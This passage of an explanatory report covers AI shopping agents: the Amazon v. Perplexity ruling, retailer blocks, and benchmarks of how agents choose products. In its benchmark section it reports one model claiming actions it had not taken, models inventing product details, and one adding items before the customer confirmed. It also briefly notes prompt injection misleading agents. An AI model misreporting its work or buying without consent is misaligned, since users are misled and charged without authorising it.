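The appeal depended on that assumption. At the hearing on 11 June, the three judges seemed unconvinced by Perplexity, though they struggled with both sides' arguments, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity’s Bid for AI Bot Access to Amazon Raises Eyebrows* (2026). On 4 August they ruled for Perplexity and vacated the injunction.

Judge Milan D. Smith, Jr., who wrote the opinion, began with how the computers connect. He took his technical description largely from a brief supporting Perplexity by the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), Firefox maker Mozilla and others. Only the browser on the user's computer contacts Amazon's servers. Perplexity's servers receive screenshots and return instructions, so Perplexity does not communicate with Amazon directly. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026)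 reports that both companies had described the system in compatible terms.

Amazon replied that Perplexity's servers are not passive, because they direct the Assistant through the protected parts of the shop, and that Perplexity therefore enters Amazon using the Assistant. The judges disagreed. They said the user accesses Amazon "with the help of the Assistant", and that receiving screenshots and sending instructions does not by itself amount to entering Amazon's servers. They also said the Assistant could not be the intruder, because the CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, a word that covers people and companies, and the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

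The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. The CFAA's wording is the same in civil and criminal cases. The judges reasoned that if Perplexity had broken into Amazon, its users might have committed a crime by helping it. They did not want to create that risk for shoppers under a law aimed at hackers.

The judges treated *Power Ventures* as different because Power Ventures' own systems had caused messages to appear on Facebook without going through a user's machine. They compared Comet with the browser extension in *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), which collected data Facebook had already sent to the user's computer. A lower court had found that this was not access. Comet does more than BrandTotal's extension, since it clicks and buys, but in both cases the company's servers had no direct connection to the website.

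The California claim failed for the same reason, because that law also concerns the person who accesses a computer or causes the access. The judges gave little weight to Amazon's evidence of harm, such as the worry that the Assistant might not pick the best price or product for a customer. They found its cybersecurity concerns unconvincing on the evidence so far. They wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

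Even though the Assistant is not a person, a court still has to decide who was using it. The user picks the task and Perplexity's software picks the clicks, so both the user and Perplexity could be said to use it. The ruling rests on the judges' finding that the user directs the visit, and on the route the data takes.

Amazon challenged that finding on 18 August, when it asked for a new hearing before 11 of the court's judges. According to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, Amazon wrote that a user may just tell the Assistant to "order paper towels", and Perplexity's software then picks Amazon, presents the user's stored login and clicks through to the secured pages. Amazon argued that the user in that case never chose to visit Amazon.

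This objection is a good one for vague requests, which are the kind agents are supposed to handle. It doesn't apply when the user asks for something from Amazon by name. Many cases will fall in between, because a person who has given Comet an Amazon login presumably expects the Assistant to use it.

The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, backed Amazon's request. MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026) quotes the association's complaint of "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for what the agent does. The court rejected the request on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports, so the August ruling stands.

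### What the ruling leaves open

The judges ruled on what "access" means in two hacking laws, for one product, on the evidence gathered for a temporary order, and wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They didn't have to decide whether a customer's permission can override a shop's refusal, because that question arises only if the developer has accessed the shop's computers.

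A court could therefore rule differently on an agent that is built differently. Agents that work in a remote browser, as Operator did, contact a shop from their developer's machines, which is much closer to the facts of *Power Ventures*. Wilson Sonsini advise developers to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their agents visit.

Protection under the ruling depends on where the browser runs, not on whether the agent discloses that it is an agent. This creates an odd incentive, because a remote agent that signs every request with its developer's name may face more risk under the CFAA than a local one that passes for a person.

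The ruling also shifts attention to the customer. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and hosts the blog, asks where users stand if Perplexity isn't liable. The judges said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service with users. Criminal charges against an ordinary shopper look unlikely after *Van Buren*, since the shopper is allowed to access the account. It is more plausible that Amazon would bring a contract claim or close the account.

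Contract law may also give Amazon a better case against Perplexity. According to Ropes & Gray, LinkedIn lost its CFAA argument against hiQ in the Ninth Circuit but later won on its user agreement, and the dispute ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction. hiQ had breached that agreement itself, partly by using fake profiles. Amazon would need to show that Perplexity, not just its customers, had agreed to Amazon's terms or was responsible for the customers' breach.

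*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies more on contract. Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. That accusation matters because the ruling depends heavily on which computers communicate with each other.

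Perplexity asked the lower court to dismiss the new complaint. Eslinger (2026) reports in *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* that, at a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's employees, might be viable. It is harder for Perplexity to attribute its own employees' use of Amazon to customers.

The judge then cut part of the lawsuit but allowed Amazon's claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed, Eslinger reports in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (1 December 2026). Amazon has not yet proved those claims. If Comet's traffic on those devices passes through Perplexity's servers, the August reasoning wouldn't cover it.

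### Should shops or users choose the agent?

Amazon and Perplexity's underlying disagreement is over who decides whether a customer may shop with an agent, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is an awkward law for settling it.

Amazon's security argument is serious. An agent with a customer's login can see addresses and past orders and can spend money, and instructions planted in a web page might mislead it. If that happens, the customer will probably complain to Amazon. Customers may also not know what they are sharing. Engadget's *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* describes a class action filed in November 2026 alleging that Comet sends Perplexity the full URL of every page a user visits, even with the Assistant unopened and the relevant privacy setting switched off. Full URLs can contain search terms or account numbers. No court has tested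 the allegation, which concerns browsing data, not purchases.

Security concerns are a better reason to require safe agents than to refuse all of them. An agent that met a strict standard for storing passwords would address much of the concern, but Amazon's terms would still require it to get the company's consent.

Disclosure seems easier to agree on. If agents identified themselves, a shop could tune its fraud checks and leave them out of its advertising figures. But identifying themselves would also make agents easy to block, which gives Perplexity a reason not to do it. Lawmakers could require agents to identify themselves and, in exchange, stop shops from rejecting them solely for being agents, but the CFAA does neither.

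Amazon and Perplexity disagree about the role of advertising in their dispute. Amazon says that AI traffic forces it to filter out false ad views before it charges advertisers, according to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*. Perplexity told the appeals court that Amazon wants to "bombard" users with ads and promote its own AI tools, as Atkins (2026) reports in *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*. Amazon disputes that motive and says it fears a worse shopping experience. Both accounts could be partly right. Amazon has an interest in showing ads, but customers generally don't share it, and an agent might be useful partly because it spares them the ads.

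Amazon also wants shops to decide whether to work with shopping agents. Its spokesperson Lara Hendrickson compared the agents with food delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part. That comparison fits a service that presents a shop's goods in its own app better than it fits software on the customer's computer. Perplexity compared the Assistant with Safari filling in an address at checkout, and nobody expects Apple to get each shop's permission for that. But Safari doesn't choose the products. The Ninth Circuit didn't resolve the comparison.

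Perplexity's spokesperson Jesse Dwyer framed the case as "the right of internet users to choose whatever AI they want". The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) supported Perplexity in court on the hacking laws. They urged the judges to reject Amazon's broad interpretation, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*. One can agree with them about the hacking laws and still think Comet should have identified itself.

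Goldman sees a risk that ordinary browsing becomes legally hazardous if every website can set binding conditions on which tools people use, but he also sees that Amazon stated its wishes clearly and that websites need some legal power to keep out hostile visitors. The customer's claim seems strongest to me when the agent does only what the customer could do by hand, works in the customer's own account, and acts openly. Comet met the first two conditions, at least as the Ninth Circuit understood it, but it did not act openly.

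### Amazon's blocks on Muse and Grok

After Meta released its own agent, Muse, Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon from it, and Meta declined. Amazon began blocking Muse on the evening of Sunday 20 September 2026, without waiting for the courts. People who sent Muse to shop there saw a pop-up stating that continued access by an unauthorised AI agent violated Amazon's Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon has also blocked Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI.

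The pop-up's wording is consistent with the law after August. It is based on a contract with the customer, which the Ninth Circuit had expressly left Amazon free to enforce, and it does not mention hacking.

According to Constantin, Amazon says that Meta never told it Muse would access its store, that the agent doesn't identify itself while browsing, and that it appears to capture and store customers' login details. Amazon also accuses Muse of scraping account data and bypassing the personalised parts of the store's pages, so that people see products that aren't based on their shopping history.

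Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods", because it can use them from secure storage without seeing them. This is consistent with Amazon's complaint, since a password hidden from the AI model can still be in Meta's storage. The arrangement protects against the model leaking the password into a web page, but Amazon's customers still have to trust a second company with their logins.

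If Muse really doesn't identify itself, Amazon must have found another way to recognise it. Amazon's earlier blocks failed against Comet, so blocking evidently works against only some agents. A block that works today may also fail after the agent's next update.

### Airlines, Kohl's and Amazon's own Buy for Me

Like Amazon, United Airlines, Delta Air Lines and the department store chain Kohl's have restricted outside agents. Airlines have long sold tickets through travel agencies under agreed terms, and Amazon's spokesperson cited that relationship as a model for shopping agents.

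A retailer that blocks shopping agents risks losing sales, because an agent that can't use one shop may buy the same paper towels from another. Amazon can take that risk because so many customers come to it directly and it has its own assistant to offer them. A small shop that depends on being found is much less able to take it.

Amazon has itself faced complaints over Buy for Me, its tool for ordering from other brands' websites. In January 2026, owners of small online shops said that Amazon had listed their products without asking. Bobo Design Studio, a Californian stationery brand, found out when orders began to arrive from unfamiliar Amazon email addresses. Some owners had deliberately stayed off Amazon, and some received orders for goods they no longer had in stock. Amazon replied that the programme helps businesses reach new customers and that shops can leave it by email.

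Buy for Me is hard to reconcile with Amazon's demand that agents respect a business's decision "about whether or not to participate", because a shop that doesn't know Amazon has listed it hasn't made any decision. Amazon does let shops opt out, whereas Perplexity and Meta kept their agents in Amazon's store after it objected. Amazon's conduct is consistent with a rule that shops may opt out, but not with one that agents need permission first.

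### How Chinese apps resisted the Doubao phone

In China, app companies forced ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to back down over a phone agent without going to court. ByteDance released a preview of the agent, based on its Doubao chatbot, on a ZTE phone in December 2025. It was built into the phone's system software, so it could read the screen and tap buttons in almost any app. A user could ask it to compare an item's price across several shopping apps and order the cheapest.

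Within days, users reported that WeChat, the messaging and payment app owned by Tencent, was logging them out or showing security warnings. They reported similar trouble with Alibaba's Taobao and Alipay. Tencent attributed the problem to its existing security measures. ByteDance stopped the agent from using WeChat, then restricted its use in banking and payment apps, some games, and schemes that reward people for using an app.

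Security is a plausible reason for these blocks, since a program that can tap anything on a phone can also send money. Tencent and Alibaba also compete with ByteDance in AI, and Alibaba wants people to shop through Qwen. The apps had more leverage than Amazon had against Comet, because someone locked out of WeChat loses their messages and means of payment, not just access to one shop. Few people would accept that to use an agent, and ByteDance backed down within about a week.

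## How well agents choose what to buy

The best AI models now pick the right product in roughly four out of five test runs, and the weakest do so in fewer than one in three. Agents are much better at meeting requirements the shopper has spelled out than at finding out what else the shopper needs.

### What a correct choice requires

"Order me a dozen large eggs" names the product, the size and the quantity, so most cartons that match will do. "Buy me a TV" names only the product, so the agent has to find out the budget, the room size and what the TV will be used with. Some of this may be in the user's profile or past orders, and the agent has to ask for the rest.

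The agent then has to check the candidates against the user's needs. Some specifications appear only deep in a listing, and some drawbacks only in the reviews. The agent also has to compare total prices, since a $480 TV with a $40 delivery fee is over a $500 budget. If nothing in the shop fits, it should buy nothing and tell the user.

### Visa's benchmark

Visa published a test of these skills, the Visa Agentic Commerce Benchmark, in November 2026. It tested 22 AI models from 12 developers on 15 shopping scenarios, such as buying a laptop or a personal care appliance, with three attempts at each. A model passed an attempt only if it uncovered every requirement by talking to the customer and then correctly decided whether to buy.

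In one scenario, the customer wants a TV. They mention that a relative recommended a brand and that they have a membership with a supplier. They don't mention their budget, the video formats the TV must support or the gaming features they want, so a model that simply buys the recommended brand fails.

The models passed 57.2% of runs overall, ranging from 28.9% for the worst model to 82.2% for the best. In 54% of the failed runs, or about 23% of all runs, the model still bought something. Some of those products may have suited the customer anyway, because under Visa's rules a model also fails if it buys before uncovering all the requirements. The other failed runs, about 20% of all runs, ended without a purchase, so the customer lost time but no money.

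Models passed all three attempts at a scenario in 34.2% of cases. If every run had an independent 57.2% chance of passing, all three would pass only about 19% of the time (0.572³). The actual rate is higher because some models reliably pass some scenarios and repeatedly fail others.

Differences between models can't explain all of this clustering. Even if every model matched either the best or the worst one, in proportions that kept the average at 57.2%, all three attempts would pass only about 31% of the time. Some scenarios must therefore be harder than others for the same model. So running a request again is a weak check for a user, because the agent may well repeat its mistake.

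A single success doesn't prove much either, because about 40% of the passed runs came from sets of three runs in which the model failed at least once.

The five models that uncovered the most hidden requirements passed 70.2% of runs, compared with 44.4% for the five that uncovered the fewest. Part of that gap is built into the test, because a model can't pass a run without uncovering every hidden requirement. The five models that cost the most per run passed 67.1% of runs, compared with 50.2% for the five cheapest.

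Visa stands to gain commercially if people shop through agents, and also if merchants and AI companies decide that agents need its safeguards. In June, Visa (2026) announced a payments partnership with OpenAI and a tool that scores how well merchants' websites work for agents. Its product chief, Forestell (2026), wrote in September that the obstacle to letting AI buy things was "not a question of AI model capabilities" (*Your AI Just Bought You a Couch. Are You Okay with That?*). The benchmark Visa published two months later suggests that capabilities are still part of the problem.

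udn's *Visa 首創「AI 智慧購物評測」 測試通過率平均僅有五成* reports slightly different figures from Visa's release for Taiwan. In that release, 56.6% of runs passed, all three attempts passed in 33% of cases, and 53% of failed runs ended in a purchase. As in the other figures, about 23% of all runs ended in a bad purchase. Neither set of figures covers checkout, payment or placing the order, so an agent that passes could still send an item to the wrong address. Visa plans to test these steps later.

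### Requirements the shopper leaves unsaid

*EComAgentBench* (Du, Li and Zhang, 2026), from the Southeast Asian online marketplace Shopee, tests in more detail how agents handle unstated needs. Its 662 tasks are built from real Amazon products and reviews. In each task, some of the shopper's requirements are in the request, some are in a profile that the agent has to look up, and the shopper reveals the rest only if the agent asks the right question. The agent can search, filter, read reviews and ask questions for up to 100 steps, and must then recommend one product.

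Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did best of seven models, completing 57.1% of tasks correctly, while the weakest completed 19.5%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 met 88.1% of the requirements stated in the user's request, but only about 70% of those it had to find in the user's profile or learn by asking a question. Nearly all the models opened the profile but then recommended products that didn't match it, so the main difficulty was using the information rather than finding it.

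The models' average accuracy also fell when requests implied more requirements, from 51.8% with one or none to 27.2% with three or more. Adding explicit requirements had no such effect. A shopper who writes "it has to fit in a carry-on bag" and gives the maximum dimensions will probably get a better result than one who only mentions an upcoming flight.

Asking more questions was not enough to ensure good choices. GPT-5.4 questioned the shopper in every task, usually at the start, and got 47.0% correct. Opus 4.6 rarely asked questions and instead searched much more. It chose better overall, though it failed to finish about 15% of tasks. An agent has to ask the right questions, and it may not know what they are until it has seen how the products differ. When choosing a TV, for example, it might learn from the listings that two similar models support different video formats, and only then ask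 about the shopper's family videos.

Agents had more trouble using reviews than any other source of evidence. They met 33.7% to 67.4% of the requirements that depended on reviewers' opinions, depending on the model. In most failures that Du and colleagues examined, the agent had not found a review that addressed the requirement.

Grocery-style orders are also difficult because the agent has to fill a whole cart. In *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification*, Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde (2026) tested eight fairly small, publicly downloadable models as shopping assistants for a simulated customer. In the general shopping trials, the final cart held exactly the right items and quantities 30% to 57% of the time.

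The mistakes differed by model. One of Alibaba's Qwen models found more of the wanted items than any other model, but about 11% of what it put in the cart was unwanted. An older Qwen model reported taking actions it had not taken, and two models invented or embellished product details about four times as often as the other models. OpenAI's small open model made 15.3% of its additions to the cart before the customer had confirmed them.

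Larger commercial models would probably do better. But the simulated customer was unusually helpful and sometimes gave the exact product name after a failed search. The shop also stocked everything the customer wanted, so these trials don't show whether the agents would have declined to buy when nothing fitted.

### What agents pick when the user has no preference

When a user asks for "a good stapler", no single product is the correct answer, but the agent has to pick one. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues measured what influences that choice. They built a mock shop that shows eight products in two rows of four, with listings taken from Amazon in categories such as toothpaste, office lamps and washing machines. An agent sees a screenshot of the page and puts one product in the cart.

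For each category, the researchers created 500 versions of the page. They shuffled the products' positions, changed prices, ratings and review counts, and randomly added "Sponsored" badges, "Overall Pick" badges or warnings that few were left. Because positions and badges were random, a consistent difference in how often a model picks products with a given position or badge must come from the position or badge, not from the products' quality.

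They then fitted a standard model of choice, the conditional logit. It gives each product a score, U, which adds up the effects of its position, badges, price, rating, reviews and the product itself. The chance that the agent picks product j is

exp(U_j) / [exp(U_1) + exp(U_2) + … + exp(U_8)].

For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" badge adds 1.06 to a product's score, which multiplies its odds of being chosen by about 2.9. A product with a 10% chance has odds of 1 to 9. With the badge, the odds become 2.9 to 9, or a chance of about 24%.

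The table shows how each change affects a product that a model would otherwise pick 10% of the time. Allouah and colleagues report the badge and rating figures, and the position and price figures are calculated from their coefficients.

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom row | 27% | 24% | 14% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
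| "Sponsored" badge | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Price 10% higher | 8.7% | 8.7% | 8.3% |

All three models preferred cheaper, better-rated and more widely reviewed products. But moving a product up one row raised its chance of being picked by more than a modest price cut did. A seller could charge about twice as much for a product in the top row, and Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 would pick it just as often. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the seller could charge only about 17% more.

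The models also tended to choose from different columns, so no single spot on the page was best for every agent. GPT-4.1 leaned strongly towards the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 towards the middle two, and Gemini 2.5 Flash towards the right-hand side.

Telling the agent to ignore position barely reduced its position bias. Telling it to prioritise price made it more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" badge, but some position bias remained. The bias also persisted when the agent received a plain list of product data instead of the page, so catalogue feeds and integrated checkout won't remove it automatically.

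A preference for the top row mainly does harm when it leads an agent to choose a worse or more expensive product. In a separate test, the researchers made listings identical except that one was slightly cheaper. GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheaper one about 9% of the time. When one listing instead had a rating 0.1 stars higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 28.7% of the time. These errors became rarer as the differences grew. The newest models in the study almost never broke an explicit instruction about budget, colour or brand.

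An update can change which products an agent chooses without the user knowing. Between the preview and the official release of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top row, and it chose different products.

All of these models date from 2025, and the mock shop had no product pages to open, so the exact numbers probably don't apply to current agents. The study also has no human comparison group. People favour the top of a page too, and may be no better than agents at ignoring it. The more lasting finding is that agents have preferences even without instructions, and users can override some of them by stating their own.

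### Shopping on live websites

*DeepShop* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) was an early test on live shopping sites, which are messier than a page of eight products. It gave agents 150 requests that combined product features with conditions such as a minimum rating, free delivery or the lowest price. The agents had particular trouble applying the shops' filters and sorting the results.

*AgenticShop* (Kim, Heo et al., 2026) tested eight systems from 2025 on searching the open web for products to recommend to shoppers, whose profiles came from real purchase histories and reviews. The score was the share of a shopper's preferences that the recommended products met, according to an AI judge that mostly agreed with human judges. ChatGPT's search tool and Claude's both scored about 38% when the request gave an exact product title. They scored 15% and 21%, respectively, when there was no request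 and they had to suggest something the shopper might like.

Agents had more trouble meeting the shopper's other preferences, such as price or reviews, than finding the product. Given an exact title, Claude found an item of the right brand and type 86% of the time, but it often failed on those other preferences. When systems failed on price, the product was over budget in about 70% of cases. Kim and colleagues suggest this happened partly because the systems struggled to add up shipping, taxes and discounts from different parts of a site.

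About a quarter of the links from ChatGPT's search tool did not lead to a usable product page, mostly because the page didn't exist. Agents that used the websites directly did better than the search tools when the researchers excluded such failures, but promotional content often distracted these agents and led them to report the wrong product information.

These scores are too old to describe today's agents, and a person's own purchases might not meet every preference on such a list either. But newer models still have trouble adding up the full cost of an order. PYMNTS reports that Alibaba.com, the Chinese group's wholesale marketplace, tested 13 models on 107 tasks from merchants' work. The best, Claude Opus 5, completed 61.7%. Agents struggled with landed costs (the full price of getting goods to the buyer), return disputes and complicated shipping routes. Household shopping is usually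 simpler, although a buyer who orders from abroad also has to work out the landed cost.

### Project Deal: agents trading real goods

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which people received actual goods, unlike in the tests covered so far. In December 2025, the company recruited 69 employees in San Francisco, gave each a $100 budget and had Claude interview them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each person then got an agent, which posted listings, haggled with the other agents and closed deals in a Slack channel. The agents couldn't check anything with their owners during this process.

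The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to exchange the goods. On average, the participants rated the deals as fair, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

In Anthropic's experiment, one employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The agent had correctly worked out what he liked, but not whether he needed another. Asking him would have settled this, but the experiment didn't allow questions after the interview. Anthropic says it doesn't think people should use agents this way in the real world.

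The company ran the market three more times without exchanging goods. In two of these runs, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. Opus agents completed about two more deals per person than Haiku agents. Across all four runs, Opus agents sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and paid $2.45 less as buyers. These differences are large because the median price was $12. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

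People didn't seem to notice a difference between the two models, and rated the fairness of their deals almost identically. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily arise by chance. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no measurable difference.

The participants were volunteers from the company that makes the agents, trading with colleagues, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence of how ordinary customers would react. The price gap is better evidence because Anthropic assigned the models at random in the mixed runs. The gap also suggests that customer satisfaction is a poor measure of how well an agent buys, because a buyer who paid $2 too much usually won't see the price a better agent would have got.

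### Fake shops and listings aimed at agents

Fake shops and prompt injection have both misled shopping agents in security tests, but these tests don't measure how often customers lose money to such attacks.

An honest-looking listing can also steer an agent without hidden instructions. Allouah and colleagues had an AI model rewrite one seller's product description to appeal to the buying agent, and told it not to invent features. In three-quarters of the experiments, the rewrite made no clear difference. In the rest, the effect was sometimes large. For example, the share of times Gemini 2.5 Flash chose one phone case rose by 23.6 percentage points. The average gain was between 2.7 and 5.6 points, depending on the buying model.

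Rewriting the description did not change the product. A seller who can test descriptions against a popular agent thousands of times therefore has an advantage unrelated to quality. Better descriptions are not a scam, though, and a clearer listing may help a buyer.

Visa has set up a directory of agents and merchants it has verified, so that each can recognise the other. Agents that bought only from listed merchants could avoid fake shops, but they would also miss honest small shops that haven't joined. The directory also doesn't show whether a genuine shop's products are any good.

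### Checking a proposed cart

A glance at the cart is enough for a dozen eggs, but a TV deserves a few minutes of checking. The best way to start is to ask the agent to list its assumptions about budget, size and use. A wrong or missing assumption on that list is easier to spot than a wrong specification in the cart, and checking the list would have caught the mistake with the second snowboard.

The user can then compare each line of the cart with the request, including the model number, pack size and quantity, and remove anything extra. For an expensive item, the user can open the product page instead of relying on the agent's summary, since agents sometimes invent features or links. Sorting the shop's results by price quickly shows whether the agent missed a cheaper equivalent. Asking the agent to check its own choice is less useful, because it tends to repeat its mistakes.

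The total should include delivery, tax and any subscription. Many shops show the full total only at the last step, so a price the agent quoted earlier may be too low. The user should also check the delivery address and date, who is selling the item and whether it can be returned.

If the shop is unfamiliar, the user should look it up separately, without following the agent's link. A famous logo, a low price and good ratings on the page don't prove that the shop is real.

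It helps to save a copy of the last page before approving the order, with the total and returns policy visible. Otherwise, as de Valois-Franklin and colleagues point out, the agent's own record may be the only evidence of the terms the shop displayed.

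## Unintended purchases by voice assistants and apps before language-model agents

Software was placing unintended orders years before OpenAI released Operator. Amazon's voice assistant ordered a dollhouse after a family's six-year-old talked to it. Children's games charged parents who thought they had entered their password for something else, and Amazon's Dash button ordered detergent without showing the price. Regulators and courts examined the games and the button in detail.

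### The dollhouse and the television report

On Christmas night 2016, six-year-old Brooke Neitzel was playing at home in Dallas with her family's new Echo Dot, a small speaker for Amazon's assistant Alexa. In NBC DFW's *6-Year-Old Orders Dollhouse, Cookies on Amazon Echo*, she recalls asking Alexa to "please order me a dollhouse and some cookies". According to The Register's *TV anchor says live on-air 'Alexa, order me a dollhouse'* (2017), the family's Amazon account recorded a different request, "Can you play dollhouse with me and get me a dollhouse?"

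Alexa ordered a KidKraft Sparkle Mansion, which news outlets priced at between $150 and $170, and four pounds of cookies. Neither Brooke's version of the request nor the log's includes a model or a price. If Brooke's version is right, Alexa did what she asked, and the only failure was that a six-year-old could place an order. Alexa may also have mistaken a game for a purchase if the log is right.

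After six-year-old Brooke accidentally ordered a dollhouse and cookies through Alexa, her mother learned of the order from a confirmation email, according to FOX 11 Los Angeles' *6-year-old accidentally orders high-end treats with Amazon's Alexa* (2017). FOX 13's *Kindergartner accidentally orders dollhouse, cookies with Amazon's Alexa* (2017) reports instead that she was puzzled by goods that had already arrived. She had not yet set the parental controls. According to a Fortune (2017) buying guide, voice purchasing was on by default and Alexa did not tell speakers apart. The family then turned on a four-digit code for purchases, according to RNB Cincy's *Six-Year-Old Girl Accidentally Orders a Dollhouse and Cookies Through Amazon's Alexa*. They kept the cookies but not the dollhouse.

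In early January 2017, a presenter on the San Diego station CW6 repeated the command on air, and viewers complained that their own Echo speakers had responded. The claims grew as other outlets picked up the story. The Register wrote that the speakers had tried to order dollhouses. Fortune (2017), citing a local report, described complaints of an "inadvertent shopping spree", and four days later reported in a buying guide that dollhouse sales on Amazon were surging.

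A log and a delivery provide evidence of the Dallas order. In San Diego, viewers' complaints make it plausible that some speakers activated and began to process the command. No invoice or delivery to a viewer's home seems to have surfaced, so the reports of completed orders remain unconfirmed. Amazon responded by telling users how to turn off voice ordering, according to IBTimes UK's *TV news anchor accidentally gets viewers' Amazon Echo devices to order dollhouses*.

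### How a password opened a window for more charges

Many children's games were free to install but sold virtual food or coins for real money. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, brought cases against Apple, Google and Amazon over these charges.

The FTC's *In the Matter of Apple Inc* (2014) describes how Apple handled in-app purchases. When a child tapped on an item such as virtual treats, a pop-up showed the item and its price, and the child could press "Buy". Apple often then asked for the account password. A parent who entered it approved that charge and also allowed the child to buy more without a password for 15 minutes. Until March 2011, entering the password to install a game also started this 15-minute period, so a child could begin spending as soon as the parent handed the device back.

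Apple did not explain the window on either screen. The pop-up showed the price, but the child could dismiss it. The parent had to respond to the password prompt, which gave no information about the charge. Single charges ranged from $0.99 to $99.99, with no limit on their number. One parent said her daughter had spent about $2,600 in a game called Tap Pet Hotel, which would take 26 purchases at the top price. Another customer's niece spent $113.46 during the window without knowing the password.

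Apple had received at least tens of thousands of complaints. In 2014 it settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and agreed to refund at least $32.5 million and to get "express, informed consent" before billing for anything inside an app. The order defines this consent as an affirmative act, such as entering a password, by which the customer authorises the charge. The act must happen close to the time of both the purchase and a clear display of the important billing information.

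For a single charge, Apple must tell the customer what they are buying, the exact amount and which account will pay. Apple can also ask for consent to future charges, but must then state which apps the consent covers, how long it lasts, how to withdraw it and which account will pay. In both cases, Apple must design the request so that the person agreeing is likely to be the account holder and not a child.

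Under the order, Apple could still let a parent enter a password once to approve 15 minutes of charges, provided it first made clear what the password would allow.

Commissioner Joshua Wright voted against the FTC's settlement with Apple. He argued that the charges had harmed a tiny share of Apple's customers, that a smooth purchase process benefited many others, and that the agency should have analysed this trade-off much more thoroughly. The majority replied that millions of dollars in unwanted charges were substantial however many customers Apple had, and that adding a few words to an existing prompt would cost almost nothing.

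The majority's reply addresses Wright's objection about the burden of a warning, since customers could keep the window, but it doesn't show how well a warning would work. The commissioners in the majority thought it unnecessary to study how customers react to different wordings, and a parent in a hurry may type a password without reading the text above it.

### Google's settlement and Amazon's defeat in court

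The FTC alleged that Google required no password for in-app charges when it introduced them in 2011. Google added a password prompt in 2012, but each entry opened a 30-minute window in which further charges needed no password, according to MediaPost's *Google To Refund $19 Million For Children's In-App Purchases*. Digital Trends reports that Google made the window optional in March 2014. That September, Google agreed to give full refunds of at least $19 million, the FTC (2014) announced.

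In March 2012 Amazon began requiring a password for in-app charges of $20 or more, so a child could still make any number of smaller purchases without one. From February 2013 it also required a password when someone attempted a second purchase within five minutes of the first, or when parental controls were on. Even then, entering the password once often authorised purchases for the next hour, according to Kelley Drye's *Federal Court Finds Amazon Liable for Kids’ In-App Purchases*.

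Amazon later required a password for first purchases on its newer tablets. The law firm Davis & Gilbert (2017) notes that owners of first-generation Kindle devices, which no longer received software updates, could still spend up to $1 at a time without a password.

Apple and Google had settled, but Amazon fought the case, and the US District Court for the Western District of Washington (2016) found it liable without a trial. Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. Amazon argued that its generous refunds meant customers had suffered no injury. The judge disagreed because many customers probably never noticed the charges, and those who did had to spend time getting their money back. The FTC quotes his conclusion that this time "constitutes additional injury".

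Amazon also argued that customers prefer a seamless purchase. The judge answered that a company can offer one and still ask for consent. He added that a clear request at the start might feel smoother than Amazon's "somewhat unpredictable" password prompts. That seems right, since few parents could have predicted when Amazon's rules would require a password.

The judge refused the FTC's request for a permanent injunction because he saw no real danger that Amazon would repeat the violation, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth. In April 2017 both sides dropped their appeals, which allowed refunds of up to $70 million to proceed.

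### Why German courts stopped the Dash button

Amazon's Dash button was a small device that a customer could stick to a washing machine, for example, and press when the detergent ran low. It cost €4.99, which Amazon credited against purchases, according to *Verbot von Amazon Dash-Button* (Becker, 2019). The customer used Amazon's phone app to connect the button to the home Wi-Fi and choose a product, and the app showed the price and quantity. After that, pressing the button placed the order, even with the phone switched off, according to the higher regional court in Munich (OLG München, 2019).

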